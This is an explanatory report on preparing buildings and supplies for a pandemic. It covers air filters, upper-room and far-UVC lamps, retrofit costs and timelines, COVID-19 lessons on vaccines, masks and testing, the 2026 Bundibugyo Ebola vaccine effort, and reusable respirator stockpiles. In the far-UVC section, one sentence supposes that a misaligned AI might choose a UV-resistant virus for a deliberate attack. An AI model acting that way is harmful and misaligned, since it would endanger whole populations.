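If the air was well mixed, the extra clean air in the Helsinki centres should have cut the dose that children inhaled from the shared air by 52–66%, yet infections fell by only 18%. If the 18% estimate is right and infections fall in proportion to dose, about 30% of the children's infections came through the centres' shared air (confidence interval 3% to 60%). The children would have caught the rest elsewhere, by touch, or from someone breathing close to their face.

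Infection through close contact is hard for any air cleaner to prevent. At 8 eACH, a particle stays in the air for an average of seven and a half minutes before the equipment removes it, but breath takes only a second or two to pass between two people in conversation. Far-UVC has an advantage because it shines on the air between them, but even at 100 eACH a virus would remain infectious for an average of 36 seconds. Hay and colleagues think close contact and touch may have mattered more than shared air in the care homes they studied. They did not measure air quality, so they can't tell whether the filters failed to clean the air or cleaned it while residents caught infections in other ways.

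Air cleaners may also remove less virus than particle counts imply. In the Swiss school they lowered particle levels by 77%, but most airborne particles contain no virus. *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* (2025) measured 19 respiratory viruses directly in American classrooms and detected virus in 98.5% of air samples. HEPA purifiers did not reduce overall viral exposure, although they reduced the variety of viruses by about a third.

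Laboratory figures for far-UVC are especially hard to apply to real rooms. Kristensen and colleagues cite one experiment in which light of 0.1–2.7 microwatts per square centimetre provided 35–184 eACH against airborne bacteria, and another in which 0.82 microwatts provided 1,480 eACH against a virus. A rough calculation for their own lamps gives only about 10 eACH in the brightest Danish rooms, which received about 4.6 millijoules per square centimetre an hour. It relies on research by Blatchley and colleagues, quoted by a commenter on the 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities report, which found that a far-UVC dose of 1 millijoule per square centimetre or less inactivates 90% of coronaviruses. A 90% reduction is equivalent to 2.3 air changes. The result would be somewhat higher if the virus needs a dose smaller than 1 millijoule.

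Other viruses may be harder to inactivate. With 254 nm light, poliovirus and rotavirus need four to five times the dose that coronaviruses do. If a new virus were equally resistant to far-UVC, the Danish lamps would provide only 2 or 3 eACH against it. Someone replying to the commenter for the report's team acknowledged that all the eACH estimates they had seen for ultraviolet came from the Covid virus or tuberculosis, which are relatively easy to inactivate. This weakness matters more in a deliberate attack than in a natural pandemic, because a terrorist group or a misaligned AI might be able to choose a virus that resists ultraviolet. That resistance wouldn't make ventilation or filtration less effective.

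### How much time slower spread would buy

The trials probably understate how much clean air would reduce infections if every public building had it. In a trial, staff, parents and visitors keep bringing in infections they caught in untreated places. If public buildings across a city were treated, fewer of those people would be infected, and each infection prevented would also prevent the ones it would have led to.

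A virus with an R0 of 3 and five days between rounds of infection would grow from one case to a million new cases per round in about 9 weeks. If clean air cut transmission by 18%, as in Helsinki, that would take 11 weeks. If it cut transmission by 52.5%, the median from 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, it would take 28 weeks, leaving 19 more weeks for testing, isolation and vaccines. An attacker could remove much of that delay by infecting many people at the start. With 10,000 initial cases, the virus would reach a million new cases per round in 3 weeks without clean air and in about 9 weeks with the 52.5% cut.

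## How quickly could buildings be fitted with filters and germicidal light?

Cleaner air could halve transmission across a population only if nearly every shared building had it. The United States had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, including schools, hospitals, offices and shops, according to the latest federal survey, summarised in the Energy Information Administration's *Energy use in commercial buildings*. How long it would take to equip them depends heavily on the method, because some equipment plugs into a socket, some needs an electrician, and a new ventilation system can take years.

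### Four ways to clean the air in an existing building

Portable air cleaners are the quickest to install, but their main drawback is noise. Kaufman (2026), in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, writes that commercial machines on their highest setting make it hard to hold a conversation, so people unplug them. When he turned one machine down from high to medium, its output halved. A school that runs its machines on medium to keep rooms quiet may therefore need twice as many to get the advertised amount of clean air.

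Buildings with air ducts can fit better filters in their existing systems. American filters carry a MERV rating, which is higher for filters that trap more particles. A MERV-13 filter, usually the densest the fan can handle, catches at least half the particles on each pass. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, an early version of a report by 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, cites a model in which HEPA filters in the ducts cut the risk of catching influenza by up to 47% for $352 a year. MERV-13 or 14 filters did nearly as well for $156. But a duct filter does nothing while the fan is off, and many buildings have no ducts. Kaufman estimates that people worldwide spend about 10% of their indoor time in ducted buildings, though he got that figure by asking three AI models.

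An electrician has to install upper-room ultraviolet lamps, and someone has to check that the harmful light stays above people's heads. The lamps may be very cheap to run. Slides published by the U.S. Department of Energy (2022) put the yearly operating cost of 1 eACH at $14 for upper-room lamps, $136 for ventilation and $109–287 for three air cleaners. But the saving depends on how many air changes the lamps really provide. A commenter on the later version of the 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities report doubted the high estimates of air changes and calculated a cost of about $100.

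The newest far-UVC lamp plugs into a socket, so it needs no electrician. The table compares the four methods for a room of 70 square metres, about the size of a classroom. The costs and air changes come mainly from 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities (2023). The lead times are rough guesses for one building, assuming the equipment is in stock.

| Method | Equipment and installation | Clean air added | Lead time | Labour | Upkeep |
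|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable air cleaners | $1,000–1,500 | 4–6 eACH | Days to weeks | Almost none | New filters; keeping the machines on |
| Better duct filters | $156–352 a year in one model | Depends on the airflow | Days to weeks | Caretaker, after checking the fan | New filters; running the fan |
| Upper-room ultraviolet | $1,500–2,500 | 8–12 eACH | Months | Designer and electrician | Cleaning and replacing lamps |
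| Far-UVC | $2,500–5,000; a newer lamp costs $500 | About 10 eACH at the older price | Weeks if plugged in, months if wired | None, or an electrician | Replacing lamps; watching ozone |

### Why the cost estimates differ so much

Richard Corsi, an engineer who studies indoor air, estimated in 2021 that putting a filter in every US public classroom would cost about $1 billion. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimate that upgrading the air systems of all US public buildings would cost $120–420 billion (90% confidence interval).

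The early version of their report shows where most of the difference comes from. The country has about 2.5 million public classrooms, so Corsi's figure works out to $400 for each, roughly the price of one portable machine. The two organisations allowed $6,000 per classroom, fifteen times as much, because they were pricing an upgrade to the whole heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) system, equivalent to 5–7 air changes an hour. That came to $15 billion for schools. They then assumed that public schools occupy 7% of commercial floorspace and scaled the cost up in proportion, to $214 billion. They later replaced this figure with the wider range.

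The scaling is crude. It assumes that warehouses cost as much per square foot to equip as schools, although warehouses contain few people and are the most common type of commercial building. On the other hand, it includes only the cost of equipping classrooms, which would make up about 28% of school floorspace if each is 70 square metres, and it leaves out the cost of the extra energy. The choice of equipment affects the total more than any of these. With the same scaling and the report's own price for portable filters, the total falls from $214 billion to $36–54 billion, and the filters would supply almost as much clean air.

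Richard Bruns of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of the report's reviewers, instead estimates the cost per unit of clean air. His figure is about $1 a year for each cubic foot per minute (cfm) added to meet ASHRAE Standard 241. This standard, published in 2023 by the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, sets how much clean air each person should have when the risk of infection is high. The standard for classrooms is 40 cfm per person, from any mix of outdoor air, filters and ultraviolet light.

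A class of 25 people therefore needs 1,000 cfm, or nearly 10 eACH in a room of 175 cubic metres. If the existing ventilation provides 1.34 air changes an hour, as it did in one classroom researchers measured, the school must add about 860 cfm, which costs $860 a year. For 2.5 million classrooms, the cost is about $2.2 billion a year. Corsi's plan is cheaper partly because it cleans much less air. At the 2023 prices in the table, $400 buys about 1.6 eACH.

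### How many buildings a year?

The country has roughly 6 million commercial buildings. If contractors retrofitted 500,000 a year, the work would take 12 years. Finishing in three years would require retrofitting 2 million a year.

These figures assume that work begins at full speed. If contractors instead fitted 500,000 buildings, or one in twelve, in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would have fitted 3.5 million after three years and would need about eight more months for the rest. A slow start therefore matters a great deal when there is little time to prepare.

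Equipment also wears out, so the number of protected buildings can't exceed the number retrofitted each year multiplied by the years each retrofit lasts. By Kaufman's figures, a far-UVC lamp fades to 70% of its original output after 11,000 hours, or about five years of working days. If owners replaced their lamps at that point, 500,000 retrofits a year could protect at most 2.5 million buildings, or 42%, because from the sixth year crews would only be replacing old lamps. Replacing a lamp is quicker than installing the first one, so the real limit would be higher, but upkeep would still take some of the labour.

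The supply of electricians limits how quickly wired equipment can be installed, but other limits may be tighter. The 2018 survey counted 96.4 billion square feet of commercial floorspace, equivalent to about 128 million rooms of 70 square metres. Suppose that 28% of this space needs upper-room ultraviolet, the same share as the classrooms, and that each room takes an electrician one day. A three-year programme would then occupy about 54,000 electricians, or 7% of the country's roughly 800,000, which is a lot but feasible. A one-year programme would need about 163,000, or a fifth, and would probably have to take them from other urgent work.

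People who can design and check ultraviolet systems are much scarcer than electricians, so 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities recommend paying for training. Portable machines and duct filters are easy to install, so the supply of fans and filter material is more likely to limit how quickly buildings get them. But first, somebody has to decide what each building needs, find the money and place an order. American schools had trouble with these steps even when Congress supplied the money.

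A programme that began with schools, care homes and hospitals would cover a large share of risky contact long before it reached half of all buildings. Public schools make up less than 2% of commercial buildings, but more than 50 million students and 6 million staff use them, about a sixth of the population.

### School ventilation before and after COVID-19

Many schools needed new equipment before the pandemic. *K-12 Education* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office, describes a national survey of school districts from autumn 2019. An estimated 41% of districts needed to update or replace heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems in at least half their schools, or about 36,000 schools in all. One Rhode Island school still had a boiler from 1931.

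Ventilation had to compete with other needs. Security was among the highest building priorities for 92% of districts, and access to technology was for 87%. Some districts had put security improvements ahead of replacing HVAC systems. Around half relied mainly on local sources such as property taxes to pay for buildings. Districts commonly pay for large projects by issuing bonds, which may require voters' approval.

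Between March 2020 and March 2021, Congress approved about $190 billion in emergency relief for schools, which districts could spend on ventilation as well as teaching and staff. At $6,000 per classroom, upgrading every public school classroom would have taken about 8% of the money. Districts had until September 2024 to commit the last and largest part.

Four years of unusually generous pandemic relief funding did not bring HVAC upgrades to most school districts. Architecture Lab's *The Outside Air Is Cleaner* cites a 2024 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which 34% of districts had used relief money to upgrade HVAC systems and 8% had installed germicidal ultraviolet. The figures don't show how many schools in each district benefited or how much clean air they gained, and they leave out work paid for in other ways.

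According to Building Design + Construction, school districts that were able to act relied heavily on increasing the air supply through existing systems and fitting better filters, while high costs and outdated buildings left many needs unmet. It makes sense to start with these changes, since turning up a fan takes hours and replacing one can take years. They help least in schools whose ventilation systems are old or missing.

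To replace a system, a district has to survey the building, commission a design, secure the money, invite bids, wait for the equipment and find a time when the rooms are empty. If the work has to happen in the summer holiday, equipment that arrives in September can delay it by a year. About a third of districts had not assessed the condition of their buildings in the ten years before GAO's survey, so many districts began without knowing which schools most needed work. Temporary relief money also suited one-off purchases better than new systems that would need maintenance for decades.

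Nobody has a full national record of what schools installed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wanted the federal Department of Education to report on school ventilation and filtration. The Energy Information Administration surveyed buildings about changes since the pandemic, but received answers for only 48 education buildings. *Energy-Related Changes in Education Buildings Following the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) acknowledges that these do not represent the rest. A government planning a fast retrofit would therefore first have to find out what is already installed.

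Portable air purifiers avoid most of these steps, and they can work in schools. The Brown University Pandemic Center summarises a 2025 trial by Bonan and colleagues, who put purifiers in randomly chosen classrooms, 95 in all, at five primary schools in Milan. Fine particles fell by 32% and pupils' absences by 12.5%. A district that wants cleaner air within one school year would do better to buy portable purifiers first and rebuild its ventilation afterwards.

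### How long older technologies took

Clean water spread slowly even though it was easier to provide than clean air. The Chelsea Waterworks in London began filtering river water through sand in 1829, but Parliament did not require the city's other water companies to do the same until the 1850s. In the United States, Jersey City began continuously chlorinating its supply in 1908, but the federal government had no general power to set binding standards for public drinking water until 1974.

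Construction took up a small part of that time. Jersey City's chlorination plant took about three months to build, and it protected everyone connected to the pipes. Air has no central plant, so owners have to treat it separately in each building, and often in each room. That takes far more decisions and more labour.

Upper-room ultraviolet has also been adopted slowly. In a 1961 study, researchers from Johns Hopkins piped air from a tuberculosis ward to two groups of guinea pigs, treating one group's air with ultraviolet first. Only animals breathing the untreated air became infected. In October 2026, CHAIR (2026), a Canadian coalition against infections caught in hospitals and elsewhere, announced pilots of an upper-room device with a Winnipeg hospital and British Columbia's health services. The pilots will test whether the device measurably reduces the spread of respiratory illness. Some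 hospitals elsewhere have used such lamps for decades, but 65 years after the Johns Hopkins study, many still see them as something to test.

### Standards and laws

Almost no American building is required to clean its air to prevent infection. Architecture Lab reports that no building code has adopted Standard 241 and that the CDC's recommended five air changes an hour are not legally binding. CDC's *Improving Air Cleanliness* (2024) gives advice on both filters and germicidal ultraviolet. The agency that manages federal buildings has studied Standard 241, according to slides for the National Academies' *Clean Air as a Public Health Strategy*. But states and localities make most decisions about indoor air, and the Brown University Pandemic Center's *State Guide for Clean Indoor Air* (2025) finds that many lack clear targets and strong, practical standards.

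Some governments have binding rules on indoor air. California has required MERV-13 filters in most new non-residential ventilation systems since 2020. Japan has regulated air quality in large buildings since 1970 and limits carbon dioxide in them to 1,000 parts per million. South Korea and Taiwan set legal limits on indoor pollutants in many public places.

Limits on carbon dioxide encourage ventilation, because outdoor air dilutes the gas people breathe out. They give owners no reason to buy filters or ultraviolet lamps, which do not remove carbon dioxide. A rule based on carbon dioxide alone can therefore push owners towards ventilation, the slowest and most expensive retrofit. Standard 241 avoids this problem by counting all three methods.

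Rules for new buildings also take a long time to affect most buildings. If owners built or thoroughly renovated 2% of buildings a year, a new code would cover about 6% in three years and 20% in ten. Owners seldom pay for filters and germicidal light themselves, so a fast programme needs either a rule for existing buildings, which 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities say usually comes last in the adoption process, or public money to install the equipment without waiting for such a rule.

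### Is far-UVC ready?

A far-UVC lamp on a shelf or stand could avoid much of this delay, and the price has fallen sharply. Kaufman compares the $2,500 Krypton-11 with the $500 Aerolamp, which is slightly more powerful. In a computer model of a 30-square-metre room, one Aerolamp provides 11.6 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH) when new and an average of 9.8 over 11,000 hours. Including $16.50 for electricity, he calculates that the Aerolamp costs $53 per eACH over five years. The cheapest portable filter costs the same per eACH at full speed and twice as much at a quieter setting.

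The lamp's advantage grows in larger rooms, because the light travels further and cleans more air before it hits a wall. Kaufman puts its five-year cost in a 240-square-metre room at $230 per eACH. His figures imply about $270 once the lamp's fading is included, compared with $848 for the cheapest filter at a quieter setting. Kaufman was responding to Damon Binder's argument for filters. Binder has since added the Aerolamp to his comparison, but thinks Kaufman may overestimate how much output filters lose at lower speeds.

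Kaufman's figure of 11.6 is the median for 25 bacteria and viruses. The individual values range from 0.4 to 44, so a buyer preparing for an unknown pathogen can't assume the median will apply.

Current lamps are also inefficient. NHS National Services Scotland found that they turned only 0.5–1% of their electricity into far-UVC, so a 15-watt lamp gave out at most 0.15 watts of it. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) might eventually do better. In *Virus inactivation and skin safety studies using far-UVC LEDs*, researchers from Columbia University and a Berlin institute found DNA damage in 8% of the outer cells of human skin samples exposed to 233 nm LEDs, compared with 45% after the same dose of 254 nm light. But in 2023, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities guessed that efficient far-UVC LEDs would need about five years of research and another five to commercialise, so they are relevant only if there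 is a long time to prepare.

NHS National Services Scotland reports no sign that filtered germicidal lamps cause immediate harm to skin or eyes, and says that cell and animal studies suggest long-term exposure is unlikely to cause non-melanoma skin cancer. But nobody has yet followed large numbers of people through decades of daily exposure.

Ozone is a more serious concern. Far-UVC produces it from oxygen in the air, and it irritates the lungs and reacts with other chemicals in the room. Kleinwaks, in *If far-UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere?*, calls the ozone from high-power lamps probably the technology's greatest safety concern and says that lamps should be used only in well-ventilated rooms. That would exclude the badly ventilated rooms that most need cleaner air. Weaker lamps or a device that removes ozone could help, but checking the result is difficult. Longview Philanthropy,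 which funds research on the problem, considers sufficiently accurate ozone monitoring prohibitively expensive at present.

In the United States, an office or school can buy a germicidal lamp without waiting for regulatory approval. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* points out that no official body therefore vouches for the lamp's safety or effectiveness, and no company wants to pay for large trials that would also help its competitors. Hospitals have more rules to consider. *Whole-Room Microbial Reduction Devices* (Martonicz, 2026) reports on a panel that discussed when a manufacturer's claims make its product a medical device, and why hospital staff should check the product's legal status instead of trusting the sales presentation. Lack of certification is another obstacle for the Aerolamp. Kaufman says it has come up when he discusses installing the lamps, and that the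 makers are working on a cheaper, certified version.

The industry might struggle with a large order. Putting two lamps in each of the 2.5 million public classrooms would take 5 million lamps, which would cost $2.5 billion at today's price. Kleinwaks, who works on indoor air at 1Day Sooner, says suppliers are so close to failure that one may go out of business before researchers have secured funding and ethical approval to study its lamps. Suppliers need customers, but customers want evidence that the lamps work, and researchers need reliable suppliers to produce that evidence.

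Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, is trying to break this deadlock by paying for the research. One of its programmes supports work on influenza A and the COVID-19 virus (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient*, 2025). Blueprint expected first results in mid-2026 but does not appear to have published any. A second programme aims to find out whether lamps reduce infections among people in real buildings. *Request for feedback on FIR EOI (Far-UVC protocol)* (Nnadi, 2026) shows that Blueprint was still inviting researchers to propose how to run such a trial in January 2026. If researchers recruited participants in 2027 and followed them through the next winter, they might have results in 2028. In a three-year window, that would leave less than two years to make and install millions of lamps.

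Governments could shorten that delay by buying lamps before the trials finish. Kleinwaks suggests that if far-UVC proves worthwhile only in a pandemic, governments could pay for widespread installation and have people switch the lamps on when one begins. Keeping the lamps off until then would limit ozone and wear. This plan would not help against a pathogen that spreads unnoticed, like the one in *AI 2027*, unless someone detected it in time to turn on the lamps.

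## What did COVID-19 show about how fast protection can be produced?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments tried to obtain vaccines, masks, tests and cleaner air at once, with far more money and public attention than protective technology usually gets. The results differed widely. Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), but people outside trials were receiving COVID-19 vaccines eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Most American school districts didn't use their relief money to upgrade their ventilation, even though air filters needed no new science.

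### Eleven months to a vaccine

Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and within two days the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 65 days after the genome was published. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech began large trials on 27 July, after 198 days, to test whether their vaccines prevented illness. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, after 326 days, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did so nine days later. Half of all Americans had completed their first course by 6 August 2021, almost 19 months after the genome was published.

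The vaccines were designed so quickly because other researchers had already done the difficult part. Both use messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein that the immune system learns to recognise. Scientists had worked on mRNA for decades, and by 2017 researchers studying MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, had found how to hold that virus's spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to bind to. Researchers might not have such a head start against an engineered pathogen from an unfamiliar family.

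In May 2020 the US health and defence departments set up Operation Warp Speed to accelerate the remaining work. Companies normally finish one phase of trials and study the results before paying for the next. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how vaccine companies instead combined phases or ran them at the same time, and began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. It also reports that agencies made contractors prioritize orders for vaccine supplies.

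By starting production early, the government risked paying for doses that nobody could use. It spread that risk over six vaccines of three types. If each had a one-in-three chance of working, and one failure didn't make another more likely, the chance that at least one would work was 91%. The government also promised to buy doses. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but in July 2020 it won a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable once the FDA authorised them. The whole programme invested more than $30 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by Rappler.

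Money could do less to shorten the efficacy trials. Researchers had to wait until enough volunteers caught COVID-19 to compare the vaccinated group with the placebo group. This took Pfizer 15 weeks, even with more than 40,000 volunteers and a rising epidemic. Deliberately infecting volunteers would be quicker, but doctors could hardly do that with a highly lethal virus they couldn't treat. The FDA took another three weeks to decide on Pfizer's application. About 300,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the time vaccinations began.

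Getting the doses into people took longer still. American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 and reached about 3 million. Poorer countries waited much longer, because rich countries had bought most of the early supply. COVAX, the international scheme meant to share vaccines fairly, made its first delivery, to Ghana, in late February 2021. Weeks later, India restricted exports from COVAX's largest supplier to deal with an outbreak at home. COVAX delivered less than half of the 2 billion doses it had hoped to provide in 2021. At the end of the year, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

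### Too few respirators, then too many

An N95 respirator is a close-fitting disposable mask that filters out at least 95% of particles. Hospitals and builders had used them for decades, so the only problem was quantity. In early March 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s. Officials estimated that health workers could need 3.5 billion in one year of a severe pandemic, or 9.6 million a day, so the stockpile would have lasted little more than a day.

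China increased production fastest. It already made about half of the world's masks, and by the end of February 2020 it was making 116 million a day, twelve times as many as at the start of the month. Most of these were simple masks, and only about 1.7 million were N95s. In the United States, 3M increased its N95 production from about 22 million a month to about 95 million by the end of the year. The masks' filter material is a mat of very fine plastic fibres, and the machines that make it can take months to build and install.

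Changing the rules helped hospitals sooner than new machines did. Most American N95s went to industry, and many lacked clearance for medical use. In March 2020 regulators let hospitals use industrial N95s, and Congress protected the manufacturers from lawsuits. But hospitals still ran short for months, and many bought counterfeits. Project N95's *The End of an Era* describes diverted shipments and widespread counterfeit equipment. Project N95, a non-profit, checked products for authenticity and distributed more than 37 million items before it closed.

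Dozens of small American companies also began making masks. By the summer of 2021, vaccinated people were buying fewer masks, cheap imports had returned, and many of these companies had laid off staff or shut down. The Texas manufacturer Prestige Ameritech had a similar experience with the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when it hired 150 extra workers, then lost most of its new orders and nearly went bankrupt. Manufacturers who remember either episode have good reason to hesitate before expanding for the next emergency.

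### Six lost weeks of testing

Laboratories knew how to test for the virus within days of seeing its genome, and German scientists published a method in mid-January 2020. The CDC designed its own test and sent kits to state laboratories in early February, but many laboratories found that one component gave false signals. Under the emergency rules, laboratories needed the FDA's permission to use their own tests, so the United States depended largely on a faulty kit for most of February. On 26 February officials let laboratories leave out the faulty component, and three days later the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to use their own tests before it had reviewed them.

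South Korea authorised a commercial test on 4 February and had tested about 140,000 people by 6 March. On that day, journalists could confirm fewer than 2,000 tests in the United States. American laboratories were doing about a million tests a day by October, so they had the technical ability to test on a large scale. But they reached that scale after the virus had spread across the country, when tracing every contact was no longer possible.

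### A filter made from a fan and tape

In August 2020 the engineer Richard Corsi and the filter manufacturer Jim Rosenthal devised an air cleaner that almost anyone could build. It is a cube of four or five MERV-13 filters taped together, with a household box fan on top that pulls air through them. The parts usually cost $60 to $120.

Engineers at the University of California, Davis, measured about 600 cubic feet of clean air a minute from a version with five filters on the fan's lowest setting, and 850 on its highest. In a classroom of 175 cubic metres, that is about 6–8 equivalent air changes an hour. At full speed, one box would supply almost all of the 860 cubic feet a minute that such a class might need to meet Standard 241. The box costs roughly a tenth as much as commercial HEPA machines for the same amount of clean air, though it is bulky and, at high speed, noisy.

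Teachers, students and other volunteers built thousands of homemade air-filter boxes, but no government set up a national programme for them. The World Health Organization did not plainly call the virus airborne until December 2021, so many head teachers had little reason to think that clean air mattered more than clean desks. The boxes also had no manufacturer to sell them, certify them or take responsibility if one caught fire.

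| Protection | Working version | Spread | What took longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA vaccines | Designed in January 2020 | Half of Americans had a full course by August 2021 | Efficacy trials, then making and giving doses |
| Laboratory tests | January 2020 | About a million a day in the US by October 2020 | A faulty kit and limits on other laboratories |
| N95 respirators | Decades earlier | 3M's US output rose about fourfold in 2020 | Machines for making filter material |
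| Box-fan filters | August 2020 | Thousands built by volunteers | Finding anyone to take responsibility |
| School ventilation | Decades earlier | A third of US districts had spent relief money on it by 2024 | Surveys, designs and finding empty rooms |

### Why some protections spread faster

In the United States, products made in a few factories and used by individuals spread faster than changes to buildings. A government can order vaccines from six companies, and each patient needs only a few minutes at a clinic. Improving the air in every school requires thousands of districts to act separately.

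American testing failed because it depended on a central design. One faulty component delayed testing across the whole country because other laboratories could not step in. South Korea avoided this by authorising several manufacturers early.

Shops and offices put up plastic screens within weeks in spring 2020. The screens were cheap, customers could see them, and no engineer had to approve them. However, they did little to stop particles floating around a room. Wuhan built a hospital with about 1,000 beds in ten days because one authority controlled the land, the money and the workforce.

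The number of separate decisions required therefore seems to matter more than whether people wear the equipment or install it in buildings. Having a tested product, a factory and a committed buyer before the emergency also helps. If that is right, portable filters and plug-in far-UVC lamps could spread more like the plastic screens than like new ventilation systems, provided health authorities clearly tell people to buy them.

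### The 100-day goal

In June 2021, during the pandemic, G7 leaders backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) concluded that the target was not yet achievable in many areas. Research funding had fallen again, treatments were the weakest area, and few countries had practised using the new arrangements in an emergency.

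A real test came four months later, on 15 May 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus. Scientists had known about this virus since 2007 but had considered it rare and concentrated on the Zaire type, according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026). They could adapt two technologies that had already produced COVID-19 vaccines, one from the University of Oxford and one from Moderna.

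The early steps towards a vaccine in the Bundibugyo emergency were fast. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI, the international vaccine funder where Lurie and Kelland work, awarded its first contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of the Oxford vaccine's active ingredient for the first trials. Volunteers received experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. But after 100 days no vaccine had been approved, and CEPI needed another $128 million to keep the programme on schedule.

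The efficacy trial began on 26 October, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026), but at first it tested only an existing vaccine against the Zaire type. The Oxford vaccine joined on 30 November, 199 days after the government declared the outbreak. In 2020 the equivalent trials of COVID-19 vaccines began 198 days after the genome appeared, so six years of preparation had not made this step faster. This is partly because the trial vaccinates the contacts of people with confirmed infections, and Lurie and Kelland considered local contact tracing far too weak to support a vaccine campaign.

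The Serum Institute has at least made about 620,000 vaccine doses in advance, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By 29 November, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, and an airborne virus could infect far more people in the same time.

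Even a vaccine that met the 100-day target could come too late for most people. The hypothetical virus used earlier to test clean air would reach a million new cases per round in about 9 weeks, but the vaccine would take just over 14. If cleaner air delayed that point to 28 weeks, the vaccine would arrive in time, but less than 14 weeks would remain to give it to people. After the first COVID-19 vaccine was authorised, the United States took 34 weeks to give half its population a full course.

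### American mRNA vaccines since the cancellations

The American government has since withdrawn much of its support for the technology behind the first COVID-19 vaccines. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended nearly $500 million of federal funding for mRNA vaccine research. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad (2025) called this a dangerous reversal that put millions of lives at risk. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat says that the closure of two other American programmes, including one that funded antiviral research centres, has disrupted the development of tests, treatments and vaccines.

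Commercial development has done better. In early 2026 the FDA declined to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, but it later agreed to. Its advisers backed the vaccine unanimously in June (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*), and the FDA approved it in August. Before the approval, NPR's *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot* (2026) said the decision had big implications for mRNA research.

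A yearly flu vaccine could give mRNA factories and their staff work between pandemics, work that the mask manufacturers lacked. That depends on sales, and Pecci (2026) warns in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* that distrust of mRNA could limit them. Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine relies on CEPI, whose backers for its Bundibugyo programme include the US State Department. American companies can therefore still make mRNA vaccines quickly, but they have less government money to develop vaccines for diseases without a regular market.

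### Reusable respirators for the first months

Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he presented a four-part plan meant largely to keep people alive until a vaccine or drug is ready. It calls for protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection and rapid development of medicines. He compares the 100-day goal with the omicron wave in China, which by his figures infected about 80% of the population within six weeks. According to the written version, *The four pillars*, the first three parts might achieve widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

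The plan depends most on elastomeric respirators, which have a flexible rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters. A good one lets in about 1% of the particles in the air. Some newer models also filter the air the wearer breathes out, so if two people both wear one, the amount of virus passing between them falls by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. Snyder-Beattie says a set of filters can last for six months of continuous use.

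A stockpile can be much smaller if the masks are reusable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* estimates that the United States has about 50 million essential workers. At one N95 per worker per day, the 540 million in the national stockpile in 2022 would have lasted less than 11 days. A six-month supply would take 9 billion N95s and cost about $9 billion. Giving each worker one reusable elastomeric respirator, at $20–40 each, would cost $1–2 billion and take up an estimated 1.5% of the warehouse space needed for an equivalent supply of N95s.

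Snyder-Beattie hopes to cut the price of a respirator to $10 by using cheaper silicone and a simpler design. *The four pillars* proposes stockpiling 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, based on studies suggesting that 12–45 million workers would need protection to keep infrastructure running. That range is so wide that the stockpile could be more than twice what is needed or leave a third of those workers without a respirator.

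Storage life is also less certain than the plan's annual cost implies. Snyder-Beattie cites 20 years for the model he favours, while the Federation of American Scientists gives 10 years for a typical facepiece and five for its filter cartridges. On the Federation's figures, the owner of a stockpile would have to replace the cartridges after five years and everything after ten.

Making 30 million respirators in a year would mean making 2.5 million a month, which looks feasible compared with 3M's 95 million N95s, although the two products need different machines. The more serious obstacle is that hardly anyone has ordered them. At the time of the interview, Snyder-Beattie knew of only one sizeable government order, from the US Department of Defense. Waiting for an emergency to order respirators would repeat the mistake of 2020. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Increasing Respiratory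 Protection for the Next Pandemic* predicts that early demand will far exceed the national stockpile and any extra production combined.

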